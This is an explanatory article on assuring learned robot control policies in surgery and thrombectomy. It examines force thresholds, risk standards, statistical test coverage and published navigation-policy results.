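# Safety and assurance of learned control policies in medical robots: force limits, worst-case testing and regulation

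## Learned controllers in medical robots and what it means to assure them

A medical robot is a powered machine that moves an instrument in or on a patient's body, such as forceps in the abdomen, a guidewire in an artery or an ultrasound probe on the skin. Its controller is the software that turns sensor readings into the next movement. In most hospital robots the controller relays the motion of a surgeon's hands, and in a few it runs a sequence that engineers wrote in advance. Research groups now also build controllers by fitting them to data. Such a controller is called a learned control policy, or "policy" for short, and is usually a neural network.

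Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When a learned policy controls an instrument that touches tissue, much of the argument concerns force, because pressing too hard can tear the tissue.

### The control loop

A robot controlled by a policy repeats a cycle in which sensors measure the scene, the policy computes a movement, and motors carry it out. The instrument touches tissue, which deforms and pushes back, and this deformation changes what the sensors measure next.

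Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, built a loop of this kind to remove the appendix from live rabbits with two robot arms. Their policy took in an endoscope image and each instrument's roll, tilt and depth through the port in the abdominal wall, but no force reading. It returned 16 small movements at a time, and the robot carried out three of them before the policy computed a new set. The computation took a median of 23.5 milliseconds, but the arm began to respond only after 85 milliseconds and then approached the commanded position gradually. At the controller's speed limit of 50 millimetres per second, an instrument travels about 4 millimetres in 85 milliseconds, so it can keep pressing after the command to retreat.

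An engineer who writes a controller by hand can include a line of code that stops the arm when measured force passes a limit, and a reviewer can read that line. A learned policy's behaviour lies in numerical parameters (the image-processing network in the rabbit experiment has 85.7 million), and nobody can read a force limit off them. The developer has to establish the limit by testing, by mathematical proof or by adding a separate component. Learning is attractive because soft tissue is hard to describe by hand. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review of 220 studies, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) note that rule-based and classical model-based control struggle with the way tissue deforms.

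### Two ways to train a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator. After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Jianu (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions*, built a simulator of the aorta, the body's main artery, and trained policies in it to steer catheters and guidewires. For such a task, a developer might reward progress towards a target vessel and penalise contact force. The choice of reward matters because a policy can collect a high total through a shortcut that no clinician would accept. And because the objective is an expected value, faster progress can offset the penalty for a rare hard push.

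Imitation learning fits a policy to recorded human demonstrations, each a series of observations paired with the person's actions. Yee and colleagues fixed sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations, 135 minutes in all, while a surgeon operated on four live rabbits. Shahid and colleagues point out that policies trained this way are brittle in situations the demonstrations do not cover. Close imitation does not guarantee safe behaviour either. In simulation, as Yee and colleagues let training adjust more layers of the image network, the error in reproducing the surgeon's actions fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs with a safety violation rose from 6% to 69%. A violation meant the instrument shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from its port, which happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the phantom or the floor.

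### Levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the autonomy scale from 0 to 5 that most of the field uses. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a version of it to the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance records from 2015 to 2023.

| Level | What the robot does, after Yang and colleagues | Example |
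|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | da Vinci, a teleoperated robot for keyhole surgery |
| 1, assistance | Guides or steadies while the surgeon keeps continuous control | Galen ES |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task that a human starts | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a strategy that a human selects or approves | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for joint surgery |
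| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None among the 49 cleared robots |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | None |

Experts disagree about which autonomy level some devices belong to. Lee and colleagues put da Vinci at level 1, although the 2017 definitions place teleoperated robots at level 0. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate bone-milling robots and laser eye surgery at level 4, and consider the pacemaker effectively level 5. Experts disagree partly because a single number combines several functions. A technical report by the International Electrotechnical Commission, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, separates these into generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result.

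The autonomy levels also don't distinguish learned controllers from programmed ones. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) traces autonomous surgery back to PROBOT, a prostate robot from 1991, and Gumbs and colleagues describe the autonomy they find in eye and bone surgery as "programmed rather than learned".

### Where patients are treated, and where policies stand

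Most of the 49 cleared robots work under a surgeon's direct control. Lee and colleagues put 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Makers had declared machine learning to the FDA for only two, and used it to align the robot with the patient, move the camera and take measurements. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, gives a more recent example. Moon Surgical's Maestro uses learned software to recognise instruments in the video and moves the camera to keep them in view. The software therefore moves a robot during surgery, but it does not manipulate tissue.

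Curl (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, reported that surgeons remotely steered the humanoid robots that operated in July 2026 with no doctor in the room. In September, Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reported that surgeons were still in control in hospitals.

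Policies that manipulate tissue remain experimental. Shahid and colleagues found no report of a reinforcement learning policy operating autonomously in a living human, and most of the evidence they reviewed came from simulation. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or regulatory-style evaluation. Their systematic search ended in May 2025, with a few later additions, so the review misses the newest animal work.

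In the rabbit experiment of September 2026, the policy completed the appendectomy, including the electric cutting, in three of four animals. The surgeon pressed keys to indicate the current phase of the operation and could take back control at any time. In the fourth animal, a joint-limit safeguard stopped the robot at hand-over, before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

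### Hazard, harm and risk control

Device makers reason about injury in the vocabulary of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. ISO (2019), the International Organization for Standardization, gives each term a narrow meaning there:

- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard.
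- Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.
- Risk control is the process of choosing and implementing measures that bring risk down to a specified level or hold it there. What remains is residual risk.

ISO confirmed the 2019 text in March 2025.

When a robot steers a guidewire through an artery, the hazard is the force that the wire can exert. Experiments on tissue give an estimate of the injury threshold, the force that damages the vessel wall, and the developer sets the device's force limit below it. A hazardous situation occurs when the wire presses on the wall harder than this limit. The harm is a perforation, with bleeding.

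van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, who convened the working group behind the standard, splits the probability of harm into P = P1 × P2: the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, times the probability that it then leads to harm. With invented figures, if the wire exceeds the limit in 1 procedure out of 100 and the wall tears in 1 of every 5 such cases, the probability of harm is 1 in 500. Tests of a policy inform P1. P2 depends largely on the tissue, and no amount of policy testing will supply it.

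Risk controls come in an order of preference. A manufacturer should first look for an inherently safe design, such as a drive too weak to injure the vessel. Next come protective measures, such as an alarm or a safety filter (a separate component that checks each action a policy proposes and changes it if it would break a limit). Warnings and user training come last. Teaching a policy to press gently makes a hard push less likely, and the manufacturer has to verify by how much, but it is not inherently safe design because the network can still command a hard push. Controls can also create new risks. For example, a filter that freezes a wire in place while the patient moves might cause the injury it was meant to prevent.

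The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. It does not clearly exclude deliberate interference. Van Vroonhoven writes that sabotage usually falls outside risk management, but that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee that hackers will attack a device.

### What a force claim has to specify

Thrombectomy (clot removal) researchers use 1.5 newtons as the figure for vessel rupture, but the claim "the robot keeps its force below 1.5 newtons" is too incomplete to check. A complete version might be: "In at least 999 of 1,000 procedures on adults with a blocked brain artery, the peak force between the guidewire tip and the artery wall stays below 1.5 newtons, and the tests support this with 95% confidence."

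Each part of a force-limit claim changes what a test must measure. A limit for one tissue does not carry over to another. Shahid and colleagues cite a robotic ultrasound study with a maximum of 10 newtons between probe and body, and they warn against treating such limits as universal. A sensor at the motor, outside the body, does not measure force at the contact point alone. It also picks up friction along the shaft, and its readings do not show whether the tip or the side of the wire is in contact. Peak force is the highest contact force in one run, and its measured value depends on the sampling rate. A sensor that takes ten readings a second can miss a push that lasts a twentieth of a second. The range of patients should match the intended use, and to claim that results apply to new patients, a developer must test on anatomy kept out of training.

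A mean force cannot replace any of this, because a brief peak barely changes it. Over a one-minute run, a push of 3 newtons that lasts a tenth of a second adds only 0.005 newtons to the mean. Averaging the peak forces across patients is better but still weak. For a quantity that is never negative, Markov's inequality limits the share of cases at or above a value t to the mean divided by t. An average peak of 0.3 newtons is therefore consistent with as many as one patient in five reaching a threshold of 1.5 newtons.

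The number of tests needed then depends on the failure rate to be ruled out and the confidence required. If n independent runs, drawn from the intended range of patients, produce no failures, the highest failure rate p consistent with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. Yee and colleagues gave each policy design 16 simulated runs, and by their slightly different method, the interval for a 0% result still extends to 19%. The three rabbit operations under policy control had no port violations, but by the formula the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. More clean runs would lower this limit but could not show that no failure exists.

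### From simulation to living patients

Developers collect these runs in settings progressively closer to a patient. In silico tests use computer simulation, where runs are inexpensive and the software can report every contact force, though only as accurately as the tissue model allows. In vitro tests use an artificial model, or phantom, such as a silicone vessel, with real friction and sensors. Ex vivo tests use tissue removed from a body, which has more lifelike mechanics but no blood flow. In vivo tests take place in living animals and then humans, with breathing, bleeding and healing, but usually with very few subjects.

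Results can improve or worsen as tests become more realistic. Across seven studies that tested policies both in simulation and on real hardware, Shahid and colleagues found that success rates on hardware ranged from 50 percentage points lower than in simulation to 10 points higher. In the rabbit project, the chosen design violated the port limit in 19% of simulated runs, but never in about 18 minutes of control on a rabbit cadaver. The software meant to recognise the phase of the operation did worse as the tests became more realistic. On the cadaver it jumped to the final phase within a median of 10.6 seconds, and in the live animals it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps, so the surgeon had to supply the phase.

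The simulated evidence on force is weaker still. Yee and colleagues used nominal stiffness values for their simulated organs rather than fitting them to the specimen. They used the shaft's displacement at the port as a warning sign of hard pushing, without converting it to newtons. They also retrained the policy from scratch on live-animal demonstrations before the final operations. The policy that operated on the living rabbits was therefore different from the one tested in the simulator and cadaver runs, with the same design but different parameters.

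## The 1.5-newton vessel rupture threshold: where a force limit comes from

Mechanical thrombectomy is an emergency treatment for stroke. A doctor passes guidewires and catheters from an artery in the groin or wrist up to the blocked artery in the brain, then pulls or sucks out the clot. Jackson, Crinnion and colleagues proposed the 1.5-newton rupture threshold in *Comparative verification of control methodology for robotic interventional neuroradiology procedures* (2023), and researchers who train policies to steer the guidewires and catheters took the figure from there. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* (2025) compares its simulated forces with this threshold, and *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026) repeats it. Both papers call the threshold "proposed".

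### The origin of the figure

Jackson and colleagues studied which hand controls suit a thrombectomy robot by having nine radiologists steer simulated devices with a joystick and with a controller that mimics the handling of a real catheter. To judge the forces, the team used a puncture force of 150 millinewtons (0.15 newtons), taken from an experiment in which a 0.4-millimetre needle pierced a white rabbit's vein.

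They derived two limits from it. Dividing by ten gave 15 millinewtons, the "maximum desirable target". They considered this too cautious, since arteries probably resist puncture better than veins, and human arteries better than rabbit arteries. So they also multiplied by ten:

0.15 N × 10 = 1.5 N

Both reasons for raising the figure are plausible, but neither implies a factor of ten, and the paper cites no measurement to support that factor. Jackson and colleagues call 1.5 newtons a "safety threshold", but by their own reasoning it is an estimate of the force that punctures an artery, with no safety margin.

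Saito and Togawa (2005) ran the rabbit experiment, reported in *Detection of needle puncture to blood vessel using puncture force measurement*, to help develop a machine that takes blood samples. They recorded the force on a needle as it entered veins in rabbits' ears, looking for a peak that the machine could use to detect when the needle was through the vein wall. A characteristic peak appeared in ten of 14 trials, but they wrote only that it was "possibly associated" with the piercing. In a closely related experiment, reported in *A Needle Puncture System for Automatic Blood Sampling*, Saito, Shibata and Mitsubayashi drove the needle through the skin first. The force peaks "varied considerably", and sometimes there was none because the skin stretched and the needle squashed the vein.

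The chain ends there, without a measurement on a human vessel, an artery or a vessel in the brain. The loading also differs, because a blood-sampling needle is sharp and cuts in from outside, whereas a guidewire has a blunt, flexible tip and presses from inside. Taken alone, this difference would mean that a guidewire needs more force than a needle to rupture a vessel, so the 1.5-newton figure could as easily be too low as too high.

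### Puncture forces in other vessels

The test with the most similar instrument comes from heart research. In *The Cobra Catheter*, Chon, Shin and colleagues (2022) tested a catheter that helps a guidewire pierce a heart vessel on purpose. They pushed a 0.014-inch guidewire, a diameter also used in brain arteries, into harvested pig hearts. It went through the vessel wall at 0.45 newtons, less than a third of the thrombectomy threshold. The result shows that 1.5 newtons is not a safe figure for vessels in general, but it does not give a limit for brain arteries, because it rests on only three measurements for a procedure that runs through the heart's veins.

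Jackson, Fischer and colleagues (2026) have since adopted a lower value, 0.70 newtons, in *Manual, Joystick, or Haptic Control*. This was the average force at which a 27-gauge needle entered small arteries in the face. The text credits the measurement to Pavicic and colleagues, but the reference list gives a different study, by Siperstein and colleagues.

Pavicic's team studied cosmetic filler injections, which can blind a patient if the filler enters an artery. According to a trade-press summary, *Study investigates whether different-sized cannulas are safer than needles* (2019), they punctured face and temple arteries 294 times in four human cadaver heads, raising the force until the instrument entered the vessel. The average force needed ranged from 0.69 newtons for a 25-gauge needle to 1.50 newtons for a 22-gauge cannula, the widest of the three they tested. These figures have a much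 firmer basis than the thrombectomy threshold, because the team tested the vessels at risk with the instruments that practitioners use. But they do not apply to every instrument of the same width. Siperstein (2022), in *The Use of a 27-Gauge Cannula in Aesthetic Medicine*, notes that 25-gauge cannulas need 0.8 to 2.2 newtons to penetrate, depending on their taper, elasticity and coating.

| Force | Tissue | Instrument | Source |
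|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 N | None; rabbit figure divided by 10 | None | Jackson and colleagues, 2023 |
| 0.15 N | Rabbit vein | 0.4 mm needle | Saito and Togawa, as cited by Jackson and colleagues |
| 0.45 N | Vessel wall in harvested pig hearts | 0.014-inch guidewire | Chon and colleagues |
| 0.70 N | Face and temple arteries of human cadavers | 27-gauge needle | *Study investigates whether different-sized cannulas are safer than needles* |
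| 1.5 N | None; rabbit figure multiplied by 10 | None | Jackson and colleagues, 2023 |

The puncture forces in the cadaver data also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.29 newtons for the 27-gauge needle. If the forces follow a normal distribution, half the punctures happened below 0.70 newtons and about one in six below 0.41. Jackson and colleagues call 0.70 newtons "highly conservative" because guidewires and catheters bend more easily than needles. That may be right for a typical artery, but a force limit also has to protect weak ones. In the risk formula P = P1 × P2, a single threshold treats P2, the chance that a hard push causes harm, as zero below the threshold and one above it, although in real tissue that chance rises gradually with force.

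*Statistical analysis of the measured strength parameters* reports tensile tests on fresh samples of the main arteries inside the skull, which give the stress and strain at which the wall fails when stretched. Calculating the force at which a wire tip breaks through would also require the contact area, the wall thickness and a model of how the wall deforms around the tip.

### What a single force leaves out

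Contact area matters because tissue responds to pressure, which is force divided by area. The flat end of a 0.014-inch wire covers about 0.1 square millimetres, so a force of 1.5 newtons produces an average pressure of 15 megapascals. The same force spread over 5 square millimetres of a catheter's side produces 0.3 megapascals.

In a Japanese national survey, 75.2% of guidewire perforations occurred while the doctor was introducing a catheter. *Numerical simulation to evaluate guidewire and catheter behavior during catheter introduction* (Takashima, Namba and colleagues, 2023) simulated that step. When a catheter slid along a guidewire already lying in a bend, the wire loaded the vessel wall more than it had when inserted alone. The contact area shrank, and the catheter's stiffness added to the wire's. Faster catheter insertion lowered the maximum force but made the wire swing more, which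 raised the risk of it straying into a small side branch. A policy rewarded only for low peak force could therefore learn to insert the catheter faster and increase that risk.

Friction along the shaft makes the force at the operator's hand differ from the force at the tip. In the bench experiments of *Microguidewire stiffness for microcatheter and aspiration catheter navigation in tortuous vessels*, a machine pushed a microcatheter through a model of the middle cerebral artery, a common site of stroke. At a sharp bend, the tip stopped while the pushing force climbed to between 0.36 and 0.57 newtons, depending on the wire. The catheter and wire then shot forward into the next branch, and the force at the hand end fell. A monitor measuring that force and set to trip at 1.5 newtons would not have tripped, even during the jump.

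The share of the pushing force that reaches the vessel wall also depends on the guidewire and its contact angle. A Japanese consensus on heart artery procedures, *Clinical expert consensus document on bailout algorithms for complications*, warns that slippery or stiff guidewires deliver more force at the tip, and that the force on the wall is greatest when the tip meets it nearly head-on. In experiments on pig aorta, there was likewise little friction or deformation when the contact angle was small.

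No one has shown that a force threshold for a healthy artery protects an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that often has a thinned wall. *Clinical and Hemodynamic Features of Aneurysm Rupture in Coil Embolization* gives rupture rates of about 1.4% to 7.7% for procedures in which doctors pack an aneurysm with metal coils.

A rupture threshold also does not cover injuries short of rupture. Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics*, give thrombectomy complication rates of 1% for vessel perforation, 2% for dissection (a tear within the layers of the vessel wall) and 9% for clot fragments travelling further into the brain. A puncture test ends when the instrument breaks through, so it does not measure the force that tears the inner layers or scrapes the lining.

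Overstretching can also cause lasting changes in an artery without rupturing it. Bell, Sullivan and Monson (2015), in *Subfailure Overstretch Induces Persistent Changes in the Passive Mechanical Response*, stretched 29 sections of middle cerebral artery from 11 sheep by up to about 50% beyond their natural length. The arteries then responded differently to a gentle stretch than they had before. The experiment was designed to study head injury, and the vessels were pulled lengthwise, so the results cannot be converted into a tip force. But they give a reason to doubt that ten pushes just below a threshold are as harmless as one.

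### Forces that human operators apply

If nobody knows which force is dangerous, the forces that skilled doctors apply are another reference. In the 2023 simulation, Jackson and colleagues recorded the force at each point of the modelled vessels. On average, between 62 and 69 points per run took more than 15 millinewtons, and about two took more than 150. The two hardest pushes by experts exceeded 600 millinewtons, and both came from the same person. None reached 1.5 newtons. Every control method therefore failed the cautious limit and passed the lenient one, so neither limit helped to choose between the methods. The forces are approximate, because the team simplified the vessel walls to a grid of springs so that the simulation could keep up with the operator.

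The 2026 experiment used a phantom instead of the simulation. It was 3D-printed in flexible resin from a patient's scan and fitted with eight force sensors. Ten interventional neuroradiologists, six of whom had more than five years of independent practice, steered a catheter and guidewire from the aorta to the right internal carotid artery in the neck. Each made two runs by hand and two with each of three robot controls: a joystick, a device-mimicking controller with force feedback, and a device-mimicking controller without it.

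The peak force at a sensor averaged 3.2 millinewtons by hand and about 7 with the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. The highest single reading was below 105 millinewtons, less than 15% of Jackson and colleagues' 0.70-newton threshold, so they concluded that all four methods were safe.

The margin is less certain than it looks. The uncertainty at each sensor was 28 millinewtons, several times the average forces, so the data are too imprecise to establish whether the hand or the robot applied more force. The eight sensors also left most of the vessel wall unmonitored, and the route ended before the arteries inside the skull, where the clot would be. The phantom contained stationary glycerin instead of flowing blood, and its walls were 1.4 millimetres thick throughout so that they could be printed.

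Other measures did differ between the methods. Navigation took 48 seconds by hand and 249 to 393 seconds with the robot. The device buckled back out of a vessel 0.13 times per run by hand and 1.56 times with the joystick. A developer who checked only whether forces stayed below the threshold would have missed both differences.

Measurements on a phantom of the aortic arch were far higher, because a sensor under the phantom measured the total force on it rather than the force at individual spots. The median was 1.59 newtons when operators steered catheters by hand into the left common carotid artery, and 0.33 newtons when they used a robotic catheter. Both experts and novices applied less force with the robot. Ordinary manual technique can therefore exceed 1.5 newtons of total force while the force at any one spot stays far below that.

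### What the START taskforce recommends

Robertshaw and colleagues wrote their position statement for the Stakeholder Taskforce for Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Robotic Thrombectomy (START), a group of clinicians, engineers, industry staff and patient representatives. A panel of 22 voted anonymously in three rounds on what developers should measure, and consensus required 80% agreement.

For tests in simulation, phantoms, and removed tissue or cadavers, the panel endorsed measuring mean and maximum contact forces at the instrument's tip, at its base and on the vessel wall. It also endorsed recording success rate, procedure time, handling errors and failures such as entering the wrong branch. For living subjects, it replaced these measures with clinical outcomes, namely how well blood flow returns and whether the procedure causes perforation, dissection, bleeding inside the skull or the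 escape of clot fragments. The panel did not consider it essential at any stage to count how often the guidewire tip touches the wall.

The statement is more cautious about force than the votes suggest. It recommends that early research concentrate on the other navigation measures, because force is a useful measure only if experts agree on how much is excessive. Robertshaw and colleagues write that an agreed threshold "may, for now, remain elusive" without a meaningful way to measure forces in patients and relate them to safety. Jackson, Robertshaw and Thomas Booth co-wrote both this statement and the 2023 paper that proposed 1.5 newtons.

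In *Force and Velocity Based Puncture Detection in Robot Assisted Retinal Vein Cannulation*, Alamdar, Patel and colleagues used needles with built-in force sensors to study how a robot can detect the moment of puncture in the retinal veins of living rabbits. Such a robot can respond to the vessel it is touching instead of relying on a force limit measured in another tissue. One obstacle to doing the same in thrombectomy is that extra measuring equipment could make the devices perform worse, as the START statement warns.

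As an alternative to a fixed threshold, the taskforce suggests recording the forces that experts apply and scoring a robot by how far it departs from them, but acknowledges that no suitable method exists yet. One difficulty is that the forces can be too small for sensors to resolve, as the average forces were in the 2026 phantom results. Matching experts' forces also would not prove a robot safe, because experts sometimes perforate vessels too.

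The taskforce's early priority is to find out how forces measured on the bench relate to complications in living subjects. This will require force recordings from many procedures, because at a perforation rate of 1%, researchers would expect about ten perforations in 1,000.

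## Thrombectomy navigation policies tested against the threshold

A thrombectomy involves two stages of navigation. The doctor first steers a guidewire and a guide catheter to one of the two internal carotid arteries, which run up the neck to the brain, and leaves the catheter there as a stable platform. The doctor then passes a much thinner micro-guidewire and micro-catheter through it and steers them to the clot, usually in the middle cerebral artery. Once there, the doctor swaps the micro-guidewire for a stent retriever, a small wire mesh that grips the clot, and pulls the clot out. The doctor follows the instruments by fluoroscopy, a live X-ray image. *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models* (Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4.4% of patients admitted with a stroke in the UK receive the treatment, although about 15% are eligible.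 Too few hospitals offer it, and moving patients between hospitals delays urgent treatment.

That shortage is the main argument for thrombectomy robots. Robertshaw's group at King's College London has trained policies for both stages of navigation and compared their simulated contact forces with the 1.5-newton threshold.

### A penalty for pushing hard

*Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* covers the second stage, from the neck into the brain. The team modeled the arteries of 12 patients from CT scans and simulated them in a physics simulator with rigid walls and no blood. They measured the stiffness of the devices on a testing machine and adjusted the friction until the simulated guidewire behaved like a real one on a test bench.

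At each step, the policy received the positions of three points near the tip of each device, as two-dimensional coordinates that software could extract from an X-ray image. It also received the previous positions, its last action and the target's location. It received no image of the arteries and no force readings. It returned a pushing speed of up to 40 millimetres per second and a rotation speed of up to 180 degrees per second for each device. During training, a run ended when the tip came within 5 millimetres of the target or after 200 steps, about 27 seconds.

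The team compared six reward functions. The first three came from an earlier simulation study, *Autonomous navigation of catheters and guidewires in mechanical thrombectomy*:

- R₁ = −0.005 − 0.001 × Δd, plus 1 on reaching the target, where Δd is the change in the remaining distance. It rewards progress and charges for time.
- R₂ comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded demonstrations. A robotics engineer supplied these by steering the simulated devices with a keyboard.
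- R₃ = R₁ + 0.001 × R₂.

R₄, R₅ and R₆ add a force penalty to the same three functions. Whenever the force F at the tip of the micro-guidewire exceeded 0.85 newtons, the reward fell by 0.01 × (F − 0.85). The team chose that level because the engineer's own tip forces never rose above 0.80 newtons, so a run like the demonstrations would incur no penalty. This comes close to the START taskforce's idea of judging a robot by the forces that experts apply, except that the engineer was not a doctor and could feel no resistance through a keyboard.

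The force penalty is small compared with the other reward terms. Under R₄, the penalty for one step at 1.5 newtons is 0.0065, barely more than the 0.005 deducted for every step. For one step at 3 newtons, twice the supposed rupture threshold, it is 0.0215, about the same as the deduction for four extra steps, or half a second of delay. Reaching the target adds 1. A policy would therefore receive more reward if pushing that hard for one step saved it a second. A larger coefficient would increase the time it had to save to offset the penalty, but the trade-off would remain. The penalty also ignores the micro-catheter and the shaft of the wire, although Takashima and colleagues found that a catheter sliding along a wire can load the vessel wall more than the wire alone.

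The team argues for this design because a hospital would not have to fit a force sensor to the guidewire. The force enters only the reward, which a trained policy no longer needs. However, the policy cannot sense a hard push during a procedure. At best it could infer one if the tip stops moving while the motor keeps advancing the wire.

### Results on two unseen anatomies

The team first trained and tested policies on a single patient's arteries. Policies trained with the two rewards based on demonstrations alone, R₂ and R₅, reached the target in only 44% of runs, and the team dropped those rewards. They then trained policies with the other four rewards on ten patients, randomly stretching the anatomy to add variety, and tested them on two patients kept out of training.

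| Reward | Force penalty | Success | Mean tip force | Time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁, progress | No | 93% | 0.29 N | 8.1 s |
| R₄, progress | Yes | 78% | 0.24 N | 4.5 s |
| R₃, progress and demonstrations | No | 88% | 0.27 N | 13.6 s |
| R₆, progress and demonstrations | Yes | 96% | 0.24 N | 7.0 s |

The penalty lowered the mean force by a statistically significant amount in both pairs. Success fell by 15 percentage points under one reward and rose by 8 under the other. The team suggests that R₆ may balance its signals best, but the difference could also be due to chance in training. The paper reports one trained policy per reward, and reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies when only the random starting values change. Several training runs per reward would show whether the penalty itself raises or lowers success.

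The average time of successful runs also fell with the penalty. The team suggests that a policy trained to avoid hard contact gets its wire caught less often, which may well be true of R₆. For R₄ there is a simpler possible explanation. The times cover only successful runs, so if the slow, difficult cases became failures, the average would fall without any run getting faster.

The success rates are probably also somewhat too high. The team tested each policy with 80 runs every 250,000 training steps, or 40 times over the planned 10 million steps, and compared the versions with the highest success rates. If those tests used the two reserved patients, as the description implies, the team used the same patients both to select each policy's best version and to evaluate it. A policy with a steady true success rate of 90% would, by chance, score about 97% in the best of 40 such tests.

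The main safety result on force is that it never exceeded 1.0 newton in any evaluation. This includes the policies trained without the penalty, so the penalty cannot explain why the force stayed below 1.5 newtons. The mean force is an indirect measure of the penalty's effect, because the penalty acts only above 0.85 newtons. The paper does not give the peak force for each reward or the share of runs that went above 0.85 newtons.

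The safety margin at 1.0 newton depends on the threshold used. This force is a third below 1.5 newtons, but above the 0.70 newtons that Jackson and colleagues adopted in 2026, and more than twice the 0.45 newtons at which a guidewire of the same diameter punctured vessel walls in pig hearts. The penalty itself begins at a force above both of these lower values.

The simulated forces are also uncertain. The team argues that elastic vessel walls might make no noticeable difference, since the last part of the carotid is rigid and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery is fairly stiff. But they acknowledge that a simulation may not fully capture how a real guidewire transmits force, and claims about force depend on this.

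### What 80 clean runs can show

None of the 80 runs in a policy's evaluation reached 1.5 newtons. If the runs were independent, the formula for clean runs, (1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, would put the 95% upper limit on the exceedance rate at about 3.7%, or one run in 27. Perforation occurs in about 1% of thrombectomies. Exceeding the threshold is not the same as perforating a vessel, but a developer would want to show that the policy exceeds it in less than 1% of runs, which takes about 300 clean runs.

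It is practical to simulate the roughly 3,000 clean runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, because at seven seconds each they take less than six hours of simulated time. Getting enough different patients is harder. The formula assumes that each run is a new random draw from the patients the device is meant for, but all 80 runs here took place in the arteries of two people. With ten target points on each side of the brain, there were only 40 combinations of patient and target, so each came up twice on average. The policy also acted without randomness during testing, so a repeat with the same starting point and target may have been nearly identical to the first run.

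Runs within one patient tend to succeed or fail together, because the same sharp bend catches the wire each time. Statisticians express this as a correlation ρ between runs in the same group, and with m runs per group the effective number of independent runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 40 runs per patient and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 80 runs are equivalent to about 16 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 3.7% to about 17%. If anatomy alone determined whether the force went too high, the 80 runs would count as only two, and the limit would be 78%. Nobody has measured ρ for contact force in these arteries, so the true limit could be anywhere from 3.7% to 78%. More runs in the same two patients would barely lower it.

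The highest force was well below 1.5 newtons, a point in the policy's favour that the count of exceedances leaves out. A developer could use that margin by fitting a statistical distribution to the peak forces and estimating how often they would exceed 1.5 newtons. But the estimate would depend on the shape of the distribution's tail, and the most dangerous event, a wire that catches and then springs free, may not follow the same distribution as ordinary contact.

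Choosing test patients well would help more than adding them at random. The team notes that 12 patients do not cover the different ways arteries at the base of the brain branch in the population. Describing vessel shape numerically would let developers see which anatomies a test set lacks. Wu, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Vascular Geometry Characterization for AI-Based Endovascular Navigation*.

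### A world model on five held-out anatomies

The 2026 study moved to the first stage, from the groin to the neck, with a thicker guidewire and catheter. It used 15 patients, ten for training and five for testing, and compared two learning methods. Soft Actor-Critic, which the team had also used for the brain arteries, trains a network that turns observations directly into movements. TD-MPC2 also learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and uses it before every movement to compare short sequences of possible actions by predicted reward.

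The reward had no force term this time. It was R₁ with a smaller time penalty. The method's ability to look ahead therefore did not directly protect the vessel wall, because two action sequences that differ only in how hard the instruments press on the wall receive the same score.

Robertshaw and colleagues divided the route into five tasks. They ran each policy 50 times per task in simulation, then ran each task five times in a phantom.

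| Task | Success in simulation, SAC / TD-MPC2 | Average peak tip force in simulation, SAC / TD-MPC2 | Success in phantom, SAC / TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis to upper aorta | 94% / 94% | 0.35 / 0.40 N | 100% / 100% |
| Aorta to left common carotid | 8% / 38% | 0.66 / 0.60 N | 0% / 0% |
| Aorta to right common carotid | 8% / 52% | 0.54 / 0.63 N | 40% / 60% |
| Left common to left internal carotid | 16% / 38% | 0.50 / 0.54 N | 100% / 100% |
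| Right common to right internal carotid | 54% / 66% | 0.46 / 0.57 N | 60% / 80% |
| All tasks | 36% / 58% | 0.50 / 0.55 N | 60% / 68% |

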